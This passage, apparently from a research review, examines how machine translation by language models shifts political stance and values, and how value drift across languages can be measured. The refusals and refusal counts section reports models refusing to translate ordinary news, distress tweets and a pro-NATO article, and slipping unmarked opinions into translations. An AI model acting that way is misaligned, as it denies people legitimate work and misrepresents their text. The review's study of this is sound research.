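Sharkey's evidence for mass ideology includes two German articles about politics, which he edited so that sentences about the left and the right had the same form. DeepL used "takes precedence over" where the public's freedom stood "über" (above) the individual's, but "is prioritised over" where individual freedom stood above social equality. It also wrote that Democrats "are in favour of" social change, while Republicans "advocate" social stability. Sharkey concludes that DeepL makes left-wing positions seem natural and right-wing ones seem like positions people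 actively push for.

Near-synonyms are weak evidence for that conclusion. In another of his tests, changing a character's name from Monika to Max turned "father" and "mother" into "dad" and "mum" throughout a story, and changing it to Theodore turned them back. DeepL's wording evidently depends on details unrelated to politics, so a few pairs of sentences aren't enough to distinguish a political lean from that kind of variation.

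The distinction is still useful because the two kinds of bias need different tests. An association learned from training texts should produce small shifts in wording that become visible only across many translations. A developer's restriction often produces a refusal, which the writer can see immediately.

### "Militant", "terrorist" and "Judea and Samaria"

Levit, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Pshititsky (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Ideological Moderation and Bias in LLM Translation*, had ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 translate politically sensitive texts between Hebrew and English. They examined contested nouns, which can reveal small shifts in stance, such as "terrorist", "militant" and "Judea and Samaria", an Israeli name for the West Bank. ChatGPT-4 moderated texts in a left-leaning direction when it translated into English, but its translations into Hebrew leaned right.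 Claude and Gemini stayed closer to the source.

ChatGPT-4 probably tended to use whichever term is common in the target language, since "the West Bank" is standard in English-language news and "Judea and Samaria" is much more common in Hebrew. A simple left-wing bias is less likely, because it should have made the Hebrew translations lean left too. The tendency would still cause drift for right-wing Israeli columnists who write in Hebrew and publish in English, because translation would regularly weaken their side of the argument. But models differ in how much they do this, and newer models have replaced all three of these.

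Human translators have made similar changes. Asscher, in *The ideological manipulation of Hebrew literature in English translation*, compared Hebrew books with the English translations that American publishers released in the 1970s and 1980s. The translations toned down historically or ethically charged passages for a largely Jewish readership. A model that tones down Hebrew texts when translating them into English may be reproducing a pattern from earlier human translations, though none of these studies traced such a link.

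The source language may also affect a translation's stance. *We're Cooked!* (Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov, 2026) cites a study by Smirnov in which translating a controversial civil-society document could make it seem legitimate or illegitimate, depending on whether the source text was in Russian or Ukrainian.

### Pronouns, obligations and metaphors in Chinese speeches

Gao and Wang (2026), in *A tale of two 'contexts'*, studied less conspicuous words. They compared ChatGPT-4o's English translations of 16 Chinese speeches, given at the UN General Assembly between 2008 and 2023, with the official interpreters' versions. Their prompts described the speaker's position and institution, the year, the audience and the wider political stance, so ChatGPT-4o had some of the knowledge an interpreter would bring.

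The interpreters used more personal pronouns. Chinese often omits the subject of a sentence, and English usually requires one, so the translator has to decide who is acting. Asia Research News' *Lingnan University study*, a summary from Wang's university, gives examples. An interpreter said, "Vaccination is our powerful weapon against COVID-19", while ChatGPT-4o wrote, "Vaccines are a powerful weapon against the pandemic". Where an interpreter said "we need to" improve the global response, ChatGPT-4o wrote that prevention and control "must be strengthened". ChatGPT-4o's version expresses a stronger obligation but omits who has to act.

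ChatGPT-4o also reduced 52.63% of culture-bound metaphors to their literal meaning. Where one interpreter said "passengers in the same boat", for example, ChatGPT-4o wrote only of working together. The interpreters kept the metaphor and conveyed its meaning in 31.6% of cases. These percentages match 10 and 6 out of 19, so the sample was probably small.

Gao and Wang conclude that ChatGPT-4o dilutes the speakers' ideology, but they also find that the interpreters amplify it, so a difference between the two versions isn't necessarily the model's error. If the Chinese sentence about vaccines has no word for "our", the interpreter added the appeal to a common cause, and ChatGPT-4o's version is closer to the source. The lost metaphors are better evidence against ChatGPT-4o, because the images are in the Chinese but missing from its English translation.

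The changes also affect tone in different ways. Using fewer pronouns and metaphors makes a speech more distant, while using "must" rather than "need to" makes it more insistent. An opinion piece put through the same process might lose warmth and sound more demanding without changing its position. The speeches all came from one government's representatives in one formal setting, so the results may not apply to personal essays or letters.

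### Worse translations for some politicians and languages

Some groups may get worse translations than others, though a worse translation doesn't necessarily shift a text's stance. In *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, Lerner and Yvon (2025) had three small open models translate 23,386 sentences from European Parliament speeches of 2011. The official record gives each sentence in 21 languages, so they could test all 420 combinations of source and target language.

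Lerner and Yvon compared the models' output with the official translations, using two automatic measures. BLEU scores the overlap in words and phrases from 0 to 100, and COMET uses a neural network to estimate quality. Because COMET scores aren't comparable between language pairs, they ranked the Parliament's eight political groups within each pair. The group with the worst translations received 0 points, the next 1 point, and so on up to 7 for the best. They averaged the points over all 420 pairs. If a model translated every group equally well, each group would average about 3.5 points. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, the larger of two Qwen models.

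| Political group | Average points (COMET) | BLEU for translations into English |
|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 6.64 | 36.35 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 5.82 | 36.60 |
| Liberals and Democrats | 4.82 | 36.04 |
| Europe of Freedom and Democracy (Eurosceptic) | 4.02 | 36.00 |
| Conservatives and Reformists | 3.41 | 35.65 |
| Greens–European Free Alliance | 1.47 | 34.67 |
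| Members without a group | 1.03 | 34.65 |
| United Left–Nordic Green Left | 0.80 | 35.01 |

The points exaggerate the gap between groups, because a group whose translations are always slightly worse gets as few points as one whose translations are always much worse. In English, the BLEU scores of the best and worst groups differ by only about 2. The source language affects BLEU scores far more. Qwen3-8B scored 44.3 when translating from Spanish into English and 28.6 when translating the same sentences from Lithuanian.

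Lerner and Yvon acknowledge that the groups may differ in topic or style, which could explain some of the gap. The scores also don't measure how a worse translation changes a speech. A mistake could make a radical speech milder, harsher or just confusing, and any of these would lower the score.

Translation quality also depends on direction. *BETA-Labeling for Multilingual Dataset Construction in Low-Resource IR* (2026) tested models such as GPT-4o mini and found that they translated into Bengali better than out of it. Similarity scores for translations from English or Russian into Bengali were often 10% to 15% higher than for the reverse. Someone translating a Bengali draft into English therefore relies on the weaker direction.

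### Cultural knowledge and the strength of feeling

A translation can keep the facts of a message but change how serious it sounds. *Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation* (Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025; published in conference proceedings in May 2026) tested this with English tweets that annotators had already labeled by severity of depression or type of irony. Six systems, including Google Translate, GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, translated the tweets into Bengali and Greek. Three language models then voted on a new label for each translation, and native speakers reviewed the ambiguous cases and checked a random sample.

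When the prompt simply asked for a translation, 78% to 89% of the tweets labelled severely depressed kept their label, depending on the system and language, compared with 40% to 57% of those labelled not depressed. Kabir and colleagues conclude that translation systematically makes depression look more severe.

But they don't report how the same three models would have labelled the original English tweets. If those models label tweets as showing depression more readily than the first annotators did, the labels would have shifted without any translation. *Myanmar XNLI* (2025) included this kind of check for a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. When new annotators relabelled the English originals, their labels matched the existing ones only 71% of the time on average.

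The irony tweets give another reason for doubt. In the category "other irony", no more than 4% kept their label with any system in either language. The models that voted on labels probably rarely chose that category, since it is unlikely that all six translation systems destroyed the same kind of irony almost completely.

Kabir and colleagues' test of cultural knowledge avoids this problem because it changed only the instruction. They asked four language models to translate the tweets from the perspective of a married, educated, middle-class man from a particular country. Overall agreement with the original labels fell by 0.0085 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But the share of tweets labelled severely depressed that kept their label fell by about 4 percentage points on average in both languages, while the share for tweets labelled not depressed rose by about half a point. This looks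 like a slight shift towards milder language.

The individual examples vary more. Native speakers found one translation that softened "suicide" to "dark thoughts" and another that intensified "I feel uneasy" to "this is driving me crazy". Another tweet used "bitch" playfully. GPT-4.1 Mini's literal Greek translation made the word much more vulgar, while its culturally adapted translation changed it to "woman", which removed both the insult and the affection.

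A writer who asks for a translation that will "sound natural to Americans" is making a similar request in the opposite direction. Kabir and colleagues didn't test translation into English, so it is unclear whether such a request would also make a complaint or a plea milder.

*Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2025) also reports a loss of extremes. It compared native speakers' texts in several languages with translations from English, scoring features such as politeness from 0 to 1. The translations scored near the middle more often and rarely scored very high or very low. The native speakers had written different texts, however, so the English originals may already have been milder. Even if translation caused the difference, this would be homogenization and not necessarily drift. Standard quality scores did little to reveal the problem, because they correlated only weakly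 or negatively with how well translations kept their style.

### When the request leaves a political question open

Some translation requests force a model to make a political guess. Gorovaia and colleagues asked eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v4 Flash, to translate English recipes without naming the target language. The requests, written in 17 languages, referred to it only as the language of an "aggressor", "enemy", "coloniser" or "neighbour". Each recipe was for either a national dish or ordinary pancakes.

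The models often guessed the target language. All eight chose Russian for at least some requests in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian and Azerbaijani. They also linked Hebrew with Arabic, Portuguese with Spanish, and Thai with Lao. Russian was the most common target other than English for almost every model and wording, even when the text was about pancakes. No Chinese model defaulted to Chinese. GPT-5 and Claude translated less often and asked for clarification more often.

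Gorovaia and colleagues emphasize that a single word changed the models' behaviour, but a neighbour and an aggressor are different things, so requests that mention one or the other should sometimes get different answers. Their 15,680 responses include ten repeats of each request at a setting that removes nearly all randomness, so the study has closer to 1,568 independent cases. The researchers warn against treating the choice of a language as an endorsement of a political position.

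The paper is inconsistent about how openly the models made these guesses. Its abstract describes the Chinese models as resolving conflicts silently, but its results show that three of the four often explained their choices, mostly by referring to war, occupation or colonization.

When a writer asks for an English translation, the model doesn't have to guess the target language. It could still make a similar guess about the content, for instance if a draft mentions "the occupied territories" without saying which ones and the model adds a name.

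### Refusals and added comments

The GDELT Project was early to complain that language models refuse to translate news. Its post *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"* is undated, but neighbouring posts in the blog's archive suggest it was written shortly after August 2023. The post says that models routinely rejected mainstream articles as contrary to their developers' values. It says that models also changed the tone of what they translated, for example by replacing "Bidenomics" with "President Biden's economic policies", which can make an attack sound neutral. Sometimes they added unmarked comments of their own to the translation, such as a statement that a Russian government claim was false.

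A follow-up post, *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation*, adds that models blocked coverage of Islam, Indigenous peoples, women's issues and discrimination far more than other topics. That would be a serious form of drift, because whole subjects would disappear from translated news. But this is one organization's observation, and neither post gives counts.

An earlier GDELT Project post, *More Experiments With LLM Translation*, gives an example of refusals that look like random errors. Google's PaLM blocked 6 of 11 attempts to translate a Chinese news item about a child who cut off a customer's hair in a beauty salon, but translated the same passage without trouble the other five times. ChatGPT never refused. A filter reacting to the story's values should have blocked every attempt, and the post calls PaLM's refusals false positives.

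Kabir and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 refused to translate the same tweets whether the target language was Bengali or Greek. Most of these tweets contained sexual material, aggressive slang, gore or drug references rather than unwelcome political opinions. Tweets expressing severe depression made up a quarter of the depression sample but about 60% of its refusals. People who need to describe a crisis in another language may therefore be among the most likely to be refused a translation.

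Sharkey tested models' political limits by asking them to translate texts in line with a given ideology, such as a feminist translation of a short story. GPT-4 refused 14 of 33 requests in late 2023, and GPT-4o refused 2 of 41 in 2025. These figures don't measure refusals of ordinary translation, because Sharkey asked for a slant. GPT-4 declined to produce a far-right version on the grounds that its job was to translate accurately and neutrally, which a writer worried about drift in stance might welcome.

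DeepSeek also refused some ordinary requests. It translated an article that blamed NATO's expansion for the war in Ukraine but wouldn't translate a comparable article that supported NATO. It translated a Taiwanese poem that ends with an appeal to embrace democracy and never let go, then deleted the translation within seconds. These are single cases. But if DeepSeek regularly blocks one side of a dispute, the translations it provides will favor the other side, whereas PaLM's errors were random.

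A larger study supports the idea that such limits depend on where the developer is based, although it didn't test translation. Noels and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in six languages. Models from all these places refused some questions and selectively omitted information, mostly in ways tailored to the developer's domestic audience.

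Refusals have probably become rarer since GDELT's complaint. Gorovaia and colleagues saw few of them, even for requests about enemies and aggressors. In February 2026, GDELT announced that it had used AI to translate about three million television news broadcasts, according to DigitalToday's *AI translates 25 years of news in 100 countries*. GDELT would hardly have used AI for this if models still routinely refused to translate news, though the announcement doesn't measure refusals.

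### Evidence that translation keeps a text's values

Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *ETHICA-MT*, tested what models do when ethical approaches to translation conflict. For instance, a translator might have to choose between reproducing an insult and sparing the person it targets. In six languages, current models mostly favoured representing the source faithfully. They varied in how well they could follow a different approach when told to.

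This suggests that current models rarely make changes that look deliberate, such as rewriting a speech to condemn its speaker. It is weaker evidence about small shifts, because a model can translate a text faithfully overall and still write "the West Bank" where the author wrote "Judea and Samaria". Asscher and colleagues also warn that a model's ethical stance is hard for both people and software to evaluate.

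*Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) comes closer to measuring values. The researchers used a language model to translate English social media posts into Polish, then trained classifiers to detect moral themes, such as care and fairness, in the originals and the translations. They compared the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random post with the theme than to a random post without it. The AUC for English and Polish differed by less than 0.02.

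That is good evidence against large random losses, since a classifier can't learn to detect moral content that translation has scrambled, but poor evidence against a uniform shift. If every translation were slightly milder than its original, a classifier trained on the translations would learn from milder examples. The posts would keep their order from least to most moral, so the AUC could stay the same. Detecting such a shift requires scoring the source and the translation on a common scale.

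Dialect was harder to translate than standard English. Some of the lowest translation scores came from collections with a lot of African American English, which a translator often has to paraphrase. The study also translated out of English, whereas most non-native writers need translation into English.

### Translating there and back

A writer who can't judge an English translation can have a model translate it back and compare the result with the original draft. This catches large mistakes but can miss shifts in stance. If a model changed "Judea and Samaria" to "the West Bank" when translating into English, and back again when translating into Hebrew, the writer would see the original phrase and assume that nothing had changed. ChatGPT-4 leans in opposite directions when translating into English and into Hebrew, which suggests that this could happen.

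Kulkarni, Latheef and colleagues, in *Downstream Effects of Translation Scale with Language Difficulty*, translated English texts into eight other languages and back, then tested how well software could retrieve texts and extract findings from radiology reports. Performance fell more for languages that the US State Department classes as harder to learn, with a rank correlation of at least 0.83 in magnitude. When they repeated the round trip, most of the loss came early, and performance then levelled off.

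The levelling off suggests that the first round trips replace unusual wording with phrases the system can translate back and forth without further change. If each round trip had added new random errors of the same size, the texts would have kept moving away from the originals.

Drift towards a default would level off too. In the earlier formula, each pass moves a text a fraction *k* of the way towards the model's default. If the default is 8, *k* is 0.6 and the text starts at 3, the first pass takes it to 6, the second to 7.2 and the third to 7.68. But a loss of detail that didn't push the text in any particular direction would also slow down, because each trip leaves less detail to lose. Kulkarni and colleagues measured how useful the texts remained for medical and search software, not their stance, so their results can't show which happened. Under either explanation, a single translation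 could cause much of the damage.

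## Scoring values in texts written in different languages

Software that scores values can give an essay and its English translation different scores even if the translation is perfect, because the same score may not mean the same thing in both languages. A researcher could easily mistake this difference for value drift. Comparing the model's translation with a human translation of the same essay removes much of the problem. But researchers have checked the software against human raters in only a few languages, and its scores may depend on a model's style as well as on a text's values.

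### Stance classifiers

A stance classifier takes a text and a topic and returns a label such as "for", "against" or "neutral". *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) used the open model Llama-3.1-70B with a prompt that defines a five-point scale. A score of 1 means the text mentions only positive aspects of the topic, 2 means about 90% of it is positive, and 3 means it is neutral or ambivalent. A scale like this might register some changes in framing that leave the stance the same, such as when gpt-5-mini played down a student's objections to self-driving cars.

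Researchers often report how well two raters agree as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa (κ) is 1 for perfect agreement between two labellers and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), two people labelled the stance of 150 sentences from reports on the war in Ukraine. They agreed on 86% of the sentences, and chance alone would have produced about 39% agreement, so κ was 0.77. Between the language model phi-4 and each person, κ was 0.62 and 0.58. Both people had native proficiency in English, so these figures provide little evidence about phi-4's accuracy in other languages.

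*Exploring Vision Language Models for Multimodal and Multilingual Stance Detection* (2025) tested several languages more directly by having models classify the same tweets in English and in translation, then checking whether their errors differed significantly between languages. This is the right kind of comparison, but it relies on the translations having kept the stance of the originals.

Another approach is to discourage a classifier, during training, from using features that reveal which language a text is in. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (2025) describes a system called ATOM that is trained this way. This might reduce differences between languages that have nothing to do with stance, but it might also remove real differences in stance if people who write in a language share ways of expressing approval.

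### Schwartz's values and moral foundations

A value classifier usually receives one sentence, sometimes with the sentences around it, and returns the values the sentence refers to, without needing a topic. Many classifiers use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, or his later list of 19. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026) gives a model definitions of all 19, including "self-direction: action" (the freedom to determine one's own actions) and "conformity: rules" (compliance with rules and obligations), and prompts it to list those present. A good classifier might find conformity in the medical applicant's "I was glad to obey" and self-direction in the polished "I chose to study medicine".

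The largest multilingual test comes from a 2024 competition. *Overview of Touché 2024* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2024) describes 2,648 news articles and political manifestos in nine languages. More than 70 value scholars annotated them sentence by sentence, marking each value and whether the sentence presents it as attained or constrained. The table shows how well the annotators for each language agreed before they discussed their differences, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa.

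| Language | Agreement (α) | Sentences with at least one value |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | 0.696 | 61.5% |
| French | 0.685 | 30.4% |
| Italian | 0.610 | 63.2% |
| Hebrew | 0.557 | 85.9% |
| Bulgarian | 0.495 | 64.1% |
| Turkish | 0.463 | 47.3% |
| Dutch | 0.411 | 36.6% |
| English | 0.409 | 30.6% |
| German | 0.367 | 53.3% |

Hebrew sentences were almost three times as likely as French ones to have a value label. The Hebrew texts may refer to values that much more often, but a different team annotated each language, so the Hebrew team may instead have labeled values more readily. Annotators found tradition in 3.1% of all Hebrew sentences and 0.6% of all French ones. Among sentences with any value label, the figures are 3.6% and 2.0%, so much of the gap in tradition could come from how readily each team labeled values at all.

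Classifiers trained on these labels are not very accurate. The usual measure is F₁, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The best entry in the competition's English setting averaged 0.28 across the 19 values, and *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) raised this to 0.332 by combining several models. Humility, which appears in 0.2% of sentences, counts as much in this average as the most common values. Language models with seven to nine billion parameters did worse than smaller models trained for the task. A classifier this weak can't show that editing changed the values in a single sentence, but an average over thousands of sentences could still be informative if the errors were the same before and after editing.

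Results look better when the texts are clearer and the choice is simpler. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), people picked the main value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts from a list of ten. Two language models had jointly selected a reference label for each text, and people agreed with these labels more often (κ = 0.756) than with each other (κ = 0.582). Independent human errors could produce this gap even if the models understood the texts no better than people did. If two people each match the reference 78% of the time and err independently, both will match it about 61% of the time (0.78 × 0.78), as they did here.

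Classifiers for moral foundations label texts for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *MFTCXplain* (2025) reports good agreement between human annotators in Portuguese, with κ above 0.6 in every category. But each of its other languages had only one annotator, so agreement could not be measured.

Authority seems especially difficult to score, and it matters a great deal in a text about obeying one's parents. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), two researchers fluent in English and Chinese rated 40 texts, many of them deliberately hard, and compared their ratings with the median of five language models. For care, the rank correlation was 0.98 between the two people and 0.65 between people and models. For authority, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.20. On average, the models' ratings were closer to the human ratings for authority than for care, so the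 low correlation may partly mean that the authority ratings varied little.

*Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* also found its largest losses for authority. The classifier's AUC was lower in Polish than in English by 0.016 for Reddit posts and 0.019 for tweets, and by 0.047 in one collection of tweets. The study attributes this to real differences in how Poles express authority. This is doubtful because the Polish texts were translations of English posts and kept the English labels. To test the explanation, native speakers would have to relabel a sample, as the study suggests.

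The annotators' culture can also affect the labels. According to *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), only people from a Western background annotated a widely used set of 5,270 arguments. A classifier trained on those labels learns what Western readers recognize as a value.

### Word lists

The simplest tool is a lexicon, a list of words that researchers have linked to particular values. Software counts these words in a text and divides by the text's length. *Whose Values?* (2025) mentions a dictionary for Schwartz's values based on Facebook updates, blog posts, essays and book chapters. The counts are reproducible and easy to check, but they ignore context, so "I refused to obey" counts as a reference to obedience.

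Lexicon scores are hard to compare across languages even when the word lists match word for word. A faithful Russian version of an English text may be shorter, partly because Russian has no articles, so four words about duty would make up a larger share of it and give it a higher score.

Lexicon scores also don't agree closely with language-model scores. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) compared the average scores of seven models with established measures, mostly based on dictionaries. The correlations were about 0.3 for sentiment and political risk, and at most about 0.55 for the other measures. A study of drift could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which kind of score it used, and neither kind can be taken as the truth.

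### Language models as judges

An LLM judge takes a text, a definition of a value and a scale, and returns a score, often with a short explanation. It needs no labelled examples and produces a score in almost any language, so it is the obvious choice for studying non-native writers. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used such judges in multilingual research.

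A judge can also compare two texts. *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare model translations with reference texts and report whether the translations were biased. The prompt included a sample answer that found "Western-centric framing". This example could encourage the judge to find Western framing even in faithful translations. Adding a second example with no bias would make the test fairer.

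Different judges often score the same text differently. Boustanifar and Mansouri had models from seven developers score executives' answers in 1,946 calls with financial analysts. All the models received the same definitions and scales, but the average rank correlation between two models was only 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment and 0.32 for integrity, which is closer to a value than sentiment is. Even when the prompt gave an explicit rule for counting specific details, the correlation was 0.23.

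Differences between calls that the models agreed on accounted for 34% of the variation in scores. Another 33% came from some models giving consistently higher scores than others, and 32% came from differences between models that varied from call to call. The study used inexpensive models chosen in November 2025. Newer, more capable models disagreed less, but their scores still differed substantially. All the calls were by large American companies, so the study doesn't show how much more models might disagree across languages.

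*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared models' labels of Schwartz values in the morals of stories from several languages. It suggests that models differ mainly in how much evidence they require before applying a label. Two models may agree that one moral is more about tradition than another, even if one model applies the tradition label less readily. Such a difference would matter less for ranking texts than for estimating how much a text's values have changed.

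Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that a judge measures the right thing, because raters can consistently agree on a wrong interpretation, as *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) notes. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) compared what European organizations wrote about AI risks in public consultations with their survey answers. Business associations expressed more concern in their texts than in the survey, while public authorities showed a smaller or opposite difference. A score describes what a text expresses in a particular setting, which may not be what its writer believes.

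### Measurement invariance

An instrument has measurement invariance if texts that express a value equally strongly get the same score in every language. In the simplest case where it fails, each language adds a constant:

score = *v* + *b*

Here *v* is the true value and *b* is the offset for the text's language. Suppose a model's translation moves the text by *d*. The naive way to measure drift is to subtract the source's score from the translation's:

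(*v* + *d* + *b*_English) − (*v* + *b*_source) = *d* + (*b*_English − *b*_source)

The result mixes drift with the difference between the judge's offsets for the two languages, and scoring more texts will not separate them. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that errors related to the variable under study distort the results even if the average error is tiny. If a judge scores Korean texts 0.1 too low and English texts 0.1 too high, its average error is zero, but every comparison between a Korean text and its English translation is off by 0.2.

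A judge's scale may also differ between languages. Suppose a judge shrinks scores in the source language to 80% of their true size but scores English correctly. Two source-language essays with true values of −0.5 and +0.5 then score −0.4 and +0.4. If a model's translation pulls both values 20% closer to zero, the English versions also score −0.4 and +0.4. The scores stay the same even though translation has made the essays' values more alike.

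Polishing keeps the text in English, but a judge might still score learners' English differently from standard English, even if both express the same values. Scoring a human-corrected version as well can control for this. Uluslu and colleagues' 450 learner essays already exist as original drafts, experts' minimal corrections and gpt-4o-mini's versions, so researchers could score the values in all three.

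### Separating drift from the offsets

Suppose a judge scores an essay on a scale from −1 to +1, where higher means more individualist. These numbers are invented.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Source | −0.40 |
| Human translation into English | −0.30 |
| Model translation into English | −0.15 |

The naive shift is the model translation's score minus the source's, or −0.15 − (−0.40) = 0.25. But the human translation also scores 0.10 higher than the source. Both translations are in English, so subtracting the human translation's score from the model translation's removes the language offset and leaves 0.15.

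The judge's scores may also depend on the way models write. Suppose it scores model-written versions of value-neutral texts, such as instructions for assembling a shelf, 0.05 higher than human-written versions. Subtracting this difference from 0.15 leaves 0.10, so only 40% of the naive shift is evidence of drift.

The last figure, 0.10, measures the model's full effect only if the human translator didn't change the essay's values. If the translator had made the essay 0.03 more individualist, the model would have made it 0.13 more individualist. The difference between the two translations would still be 0.10, which may be the more useful comparison for a writer choosing between a model and a professional translator.

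One essay isn't enough to establish drift, because the difference between the two translations varies from essay to essay. If its standard deviation is 0.3, the average over 100 essays has a standard error of 0.03. The correction of 0.05 is also an estimate. If it comes from 100 neutral texts that vary as much, it also has a standard error of 0.03, and the combined standard error is √(0.03² + 0.03²), or about 0.042. A drift of 0.10 after correction would then be about 2.4 standard errors from zero, which is enough to be fairly confident that it isn't chance.

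### Why not translate everything into English first?

Researchers commonly translate every text into English so that a single English instrument can score them all. Most teams in the 2024 competition whose methods Kiesel and colleagues describe used only the English translations, which came from DeepL or, for Hebrew, Google Translate. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* points out that only about 14% of the sentences in this English dataset were originally in English. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), participants chose the values behind their answers, and GPT-5.4 assigned these values to Schwartz's categories using English translations of them.

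Translating all the texts into one language before scoring them is often reasonable for comparing texts by topic or party, but not for measuring drift, because translation is the process under study. If a researcher translates the source essay with the same model that the writer used, the two English texts will be nearly identical, so the measured drift will be close to zero however much the model changed the essay.

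A different translator would avoid that outcome but could introduce another shift. *Метрики культурно-семантической эквивалентности для больших языковых моделей* (2026) had a language model translate 483 Russian and 483 Lingala texts into English and back, and measured how they moved in embedding space along an axis between two opposed concepts. The Lingala texts moved slightly but consistently in one direction, while the Russian ones did not. A position on such an axis isn't a validated score for a value, and the Lingala texts were blocks of six consecutive lines from a larger collection rather than complete documents. But the result shows how translation could create a difference between languages that wasn't in the originals.

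### Judges that share the editor's habits

An LLM judge can miss drift for the same reason that an editing model causes it. If a model replaces "my parents decided" with "with my parents' support" because it has learned to treat the two phrases as nearly equivalent, it will probably also give them similar scores. A judge from another developer helps only if it has different defaults. The Chinese and American models that Haslett and colleagues tested all leaned towards American answers, so even a judge from another country may not detect a shift in that direction.

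A judge can also make the opposite mistake and report drift where only the style has changed. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research in which models overrated their own output, perhaps because they favour text that is predictable to them. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) adds that judges can favour text from related models.

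*Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o favours machine-translated text. For 200 items in each of 30 languages, GPT-4o chose between a human text and a version produced by back-translation. Zhang and colleagues presented each pair in both orders, kept only the cases where GPT-4o made the same choice twice, and calculated the share in which it chose the machine version. This share was low in languages with plenty of training data and much higher in languages with little. Machine versions tended to win when the model's representations of them were closer to English or when they were more predictable to the model.

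Zhang and colleagues call this share "bias severity". A judge that chose at random would score 0.5, and a score below 0.5 means that the judge chose the human text more often than not. An open model they trained as a judge in the ordinary way scored 0.247 on machine-translated text and 0.314 on its own output, so it usually preferred the human text. Special training reduced these scores to 0.083 and 0.219. The judges should probably have chosen the human text even more often, but that is a weaker finding than a general preference for machine text.

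Judges may also favour English itself. Zhou and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-5.1, choose between correct and incorrect answers to exam questions. When the question was in English and the answers were in different languages, most models tended to choose the English answer, whether or not it was correct. Predictability explained only part of this preference. So a researcher who shows a judge a Korean essay beside its English translation can't assume that the judge will treat them equally. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) tests for this by changing the language and checking whether the verdict stays the same.

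These experiments concern quality or correctness, and a judge that rates model prose as better won't necessarily rate it as more individualist. The judge's two possible errors, missing changes in values and reacting to the style of model prose, can also cancel out. If the true drift is 0.10 and the judge misses half of it but adds 0.05 for model prose, the measured drift is 0.10. Correcting for the reaction to style then makes the estimate less accurate by lowering it to 0.05. Neutral texts can be used to detect the reaction to style, but not whether the judge misses changes in values.

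### Controls

Human translations are the most important control for translated texts. Having two or more professionals translate each text would show how much they differ, which matters because the UN interpreters in Gao and Wang's study amplified the speakers' ideology. Human translations can also help the judge. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that an LLM judge assessed culture-specific passages from novels substantially more reliably when it was given reference translations.

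The neutral texts serve as a control, because any difference in their value scores must come from something other than values. They should resemble the real texts in length, genre and formality. Instructions for assembling a shelf may be too simple, since Zhou and colleagues found larger differences between languages in the humanities and social sciences than in mathematics and engineering. A neutral description of a family dinner might better match a personal essay.

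Researchers also need texts with a known change in values. They could ask bilingual writers to write pairs of texts that differ only in whether they present a decision as a duty or a personal choice. If a judge gives both versions similar scores, its failure to find drift in other texts is weak evidence that their values stayed the same.

Bilingual raters from the source culture can judge whether a translation has changed what a phrase means to the people who use it. They should not know which English version came from the model, and half of them should read the English first. Their ratings may also be offset between languages, since the same person might find obedience stranger in English than in Korean, but comparing their ratings of the two English versions removes most of this offset. Such raters are expensive, so a practical compromise is to have them check a sample of the judge's scores.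 *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* took a similar approach to translations from Pali, an ancient language of India, with 500 of 3,000 items checked by hand.

In *Whose Values?*, Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha (2025) had language models rewrite constructive comments on homophobic and Islamophobic discussion threads. Human raters found that the rewritten comments expressed conservative values less, and benevolence and universalism more. This is closer to evidence of value drift than any measure of style is. But kinder, more inclusive language may be part of what makes a comment on such a thread constructive, so the models may have been doing what the task required.

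Judges from several developers should score every version of a text. Subtracting each judge's score for one version from its score for the other removes any constant difference between judges. Judges also differ in how they score particular texts. Averaging their scores can reduce these differences, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share. In Boustanifar and Mansouri's study, the average of seven models ranked texts reliably for ten of the thirteen measures but gave reliable score levels for only five.

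Finally, each language needs its own calibration. Native speakers rate a sample of original texts, and researchers adjust the judge's scores or cutoffs for that language to match. Cutoffs can matter a great deal. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, adjusting a single classifier's cutoffs raised F₁ from 0.28 to 0.315, about two-thirds of the total improvement to 0.332. But calibration makes languages comparable only if the raters use the same standard. If French and Hebrew raters differ as much as the teams in the 2024 competition may have, calibrating to each group would build their differences into the scores. Bilingual raters can help connect two languages' scales by scoring texts in both. However, Korean–English and Hebrew–English raters can connect the Korean and Hebrew scales only if both groups rate some of the same English texts.

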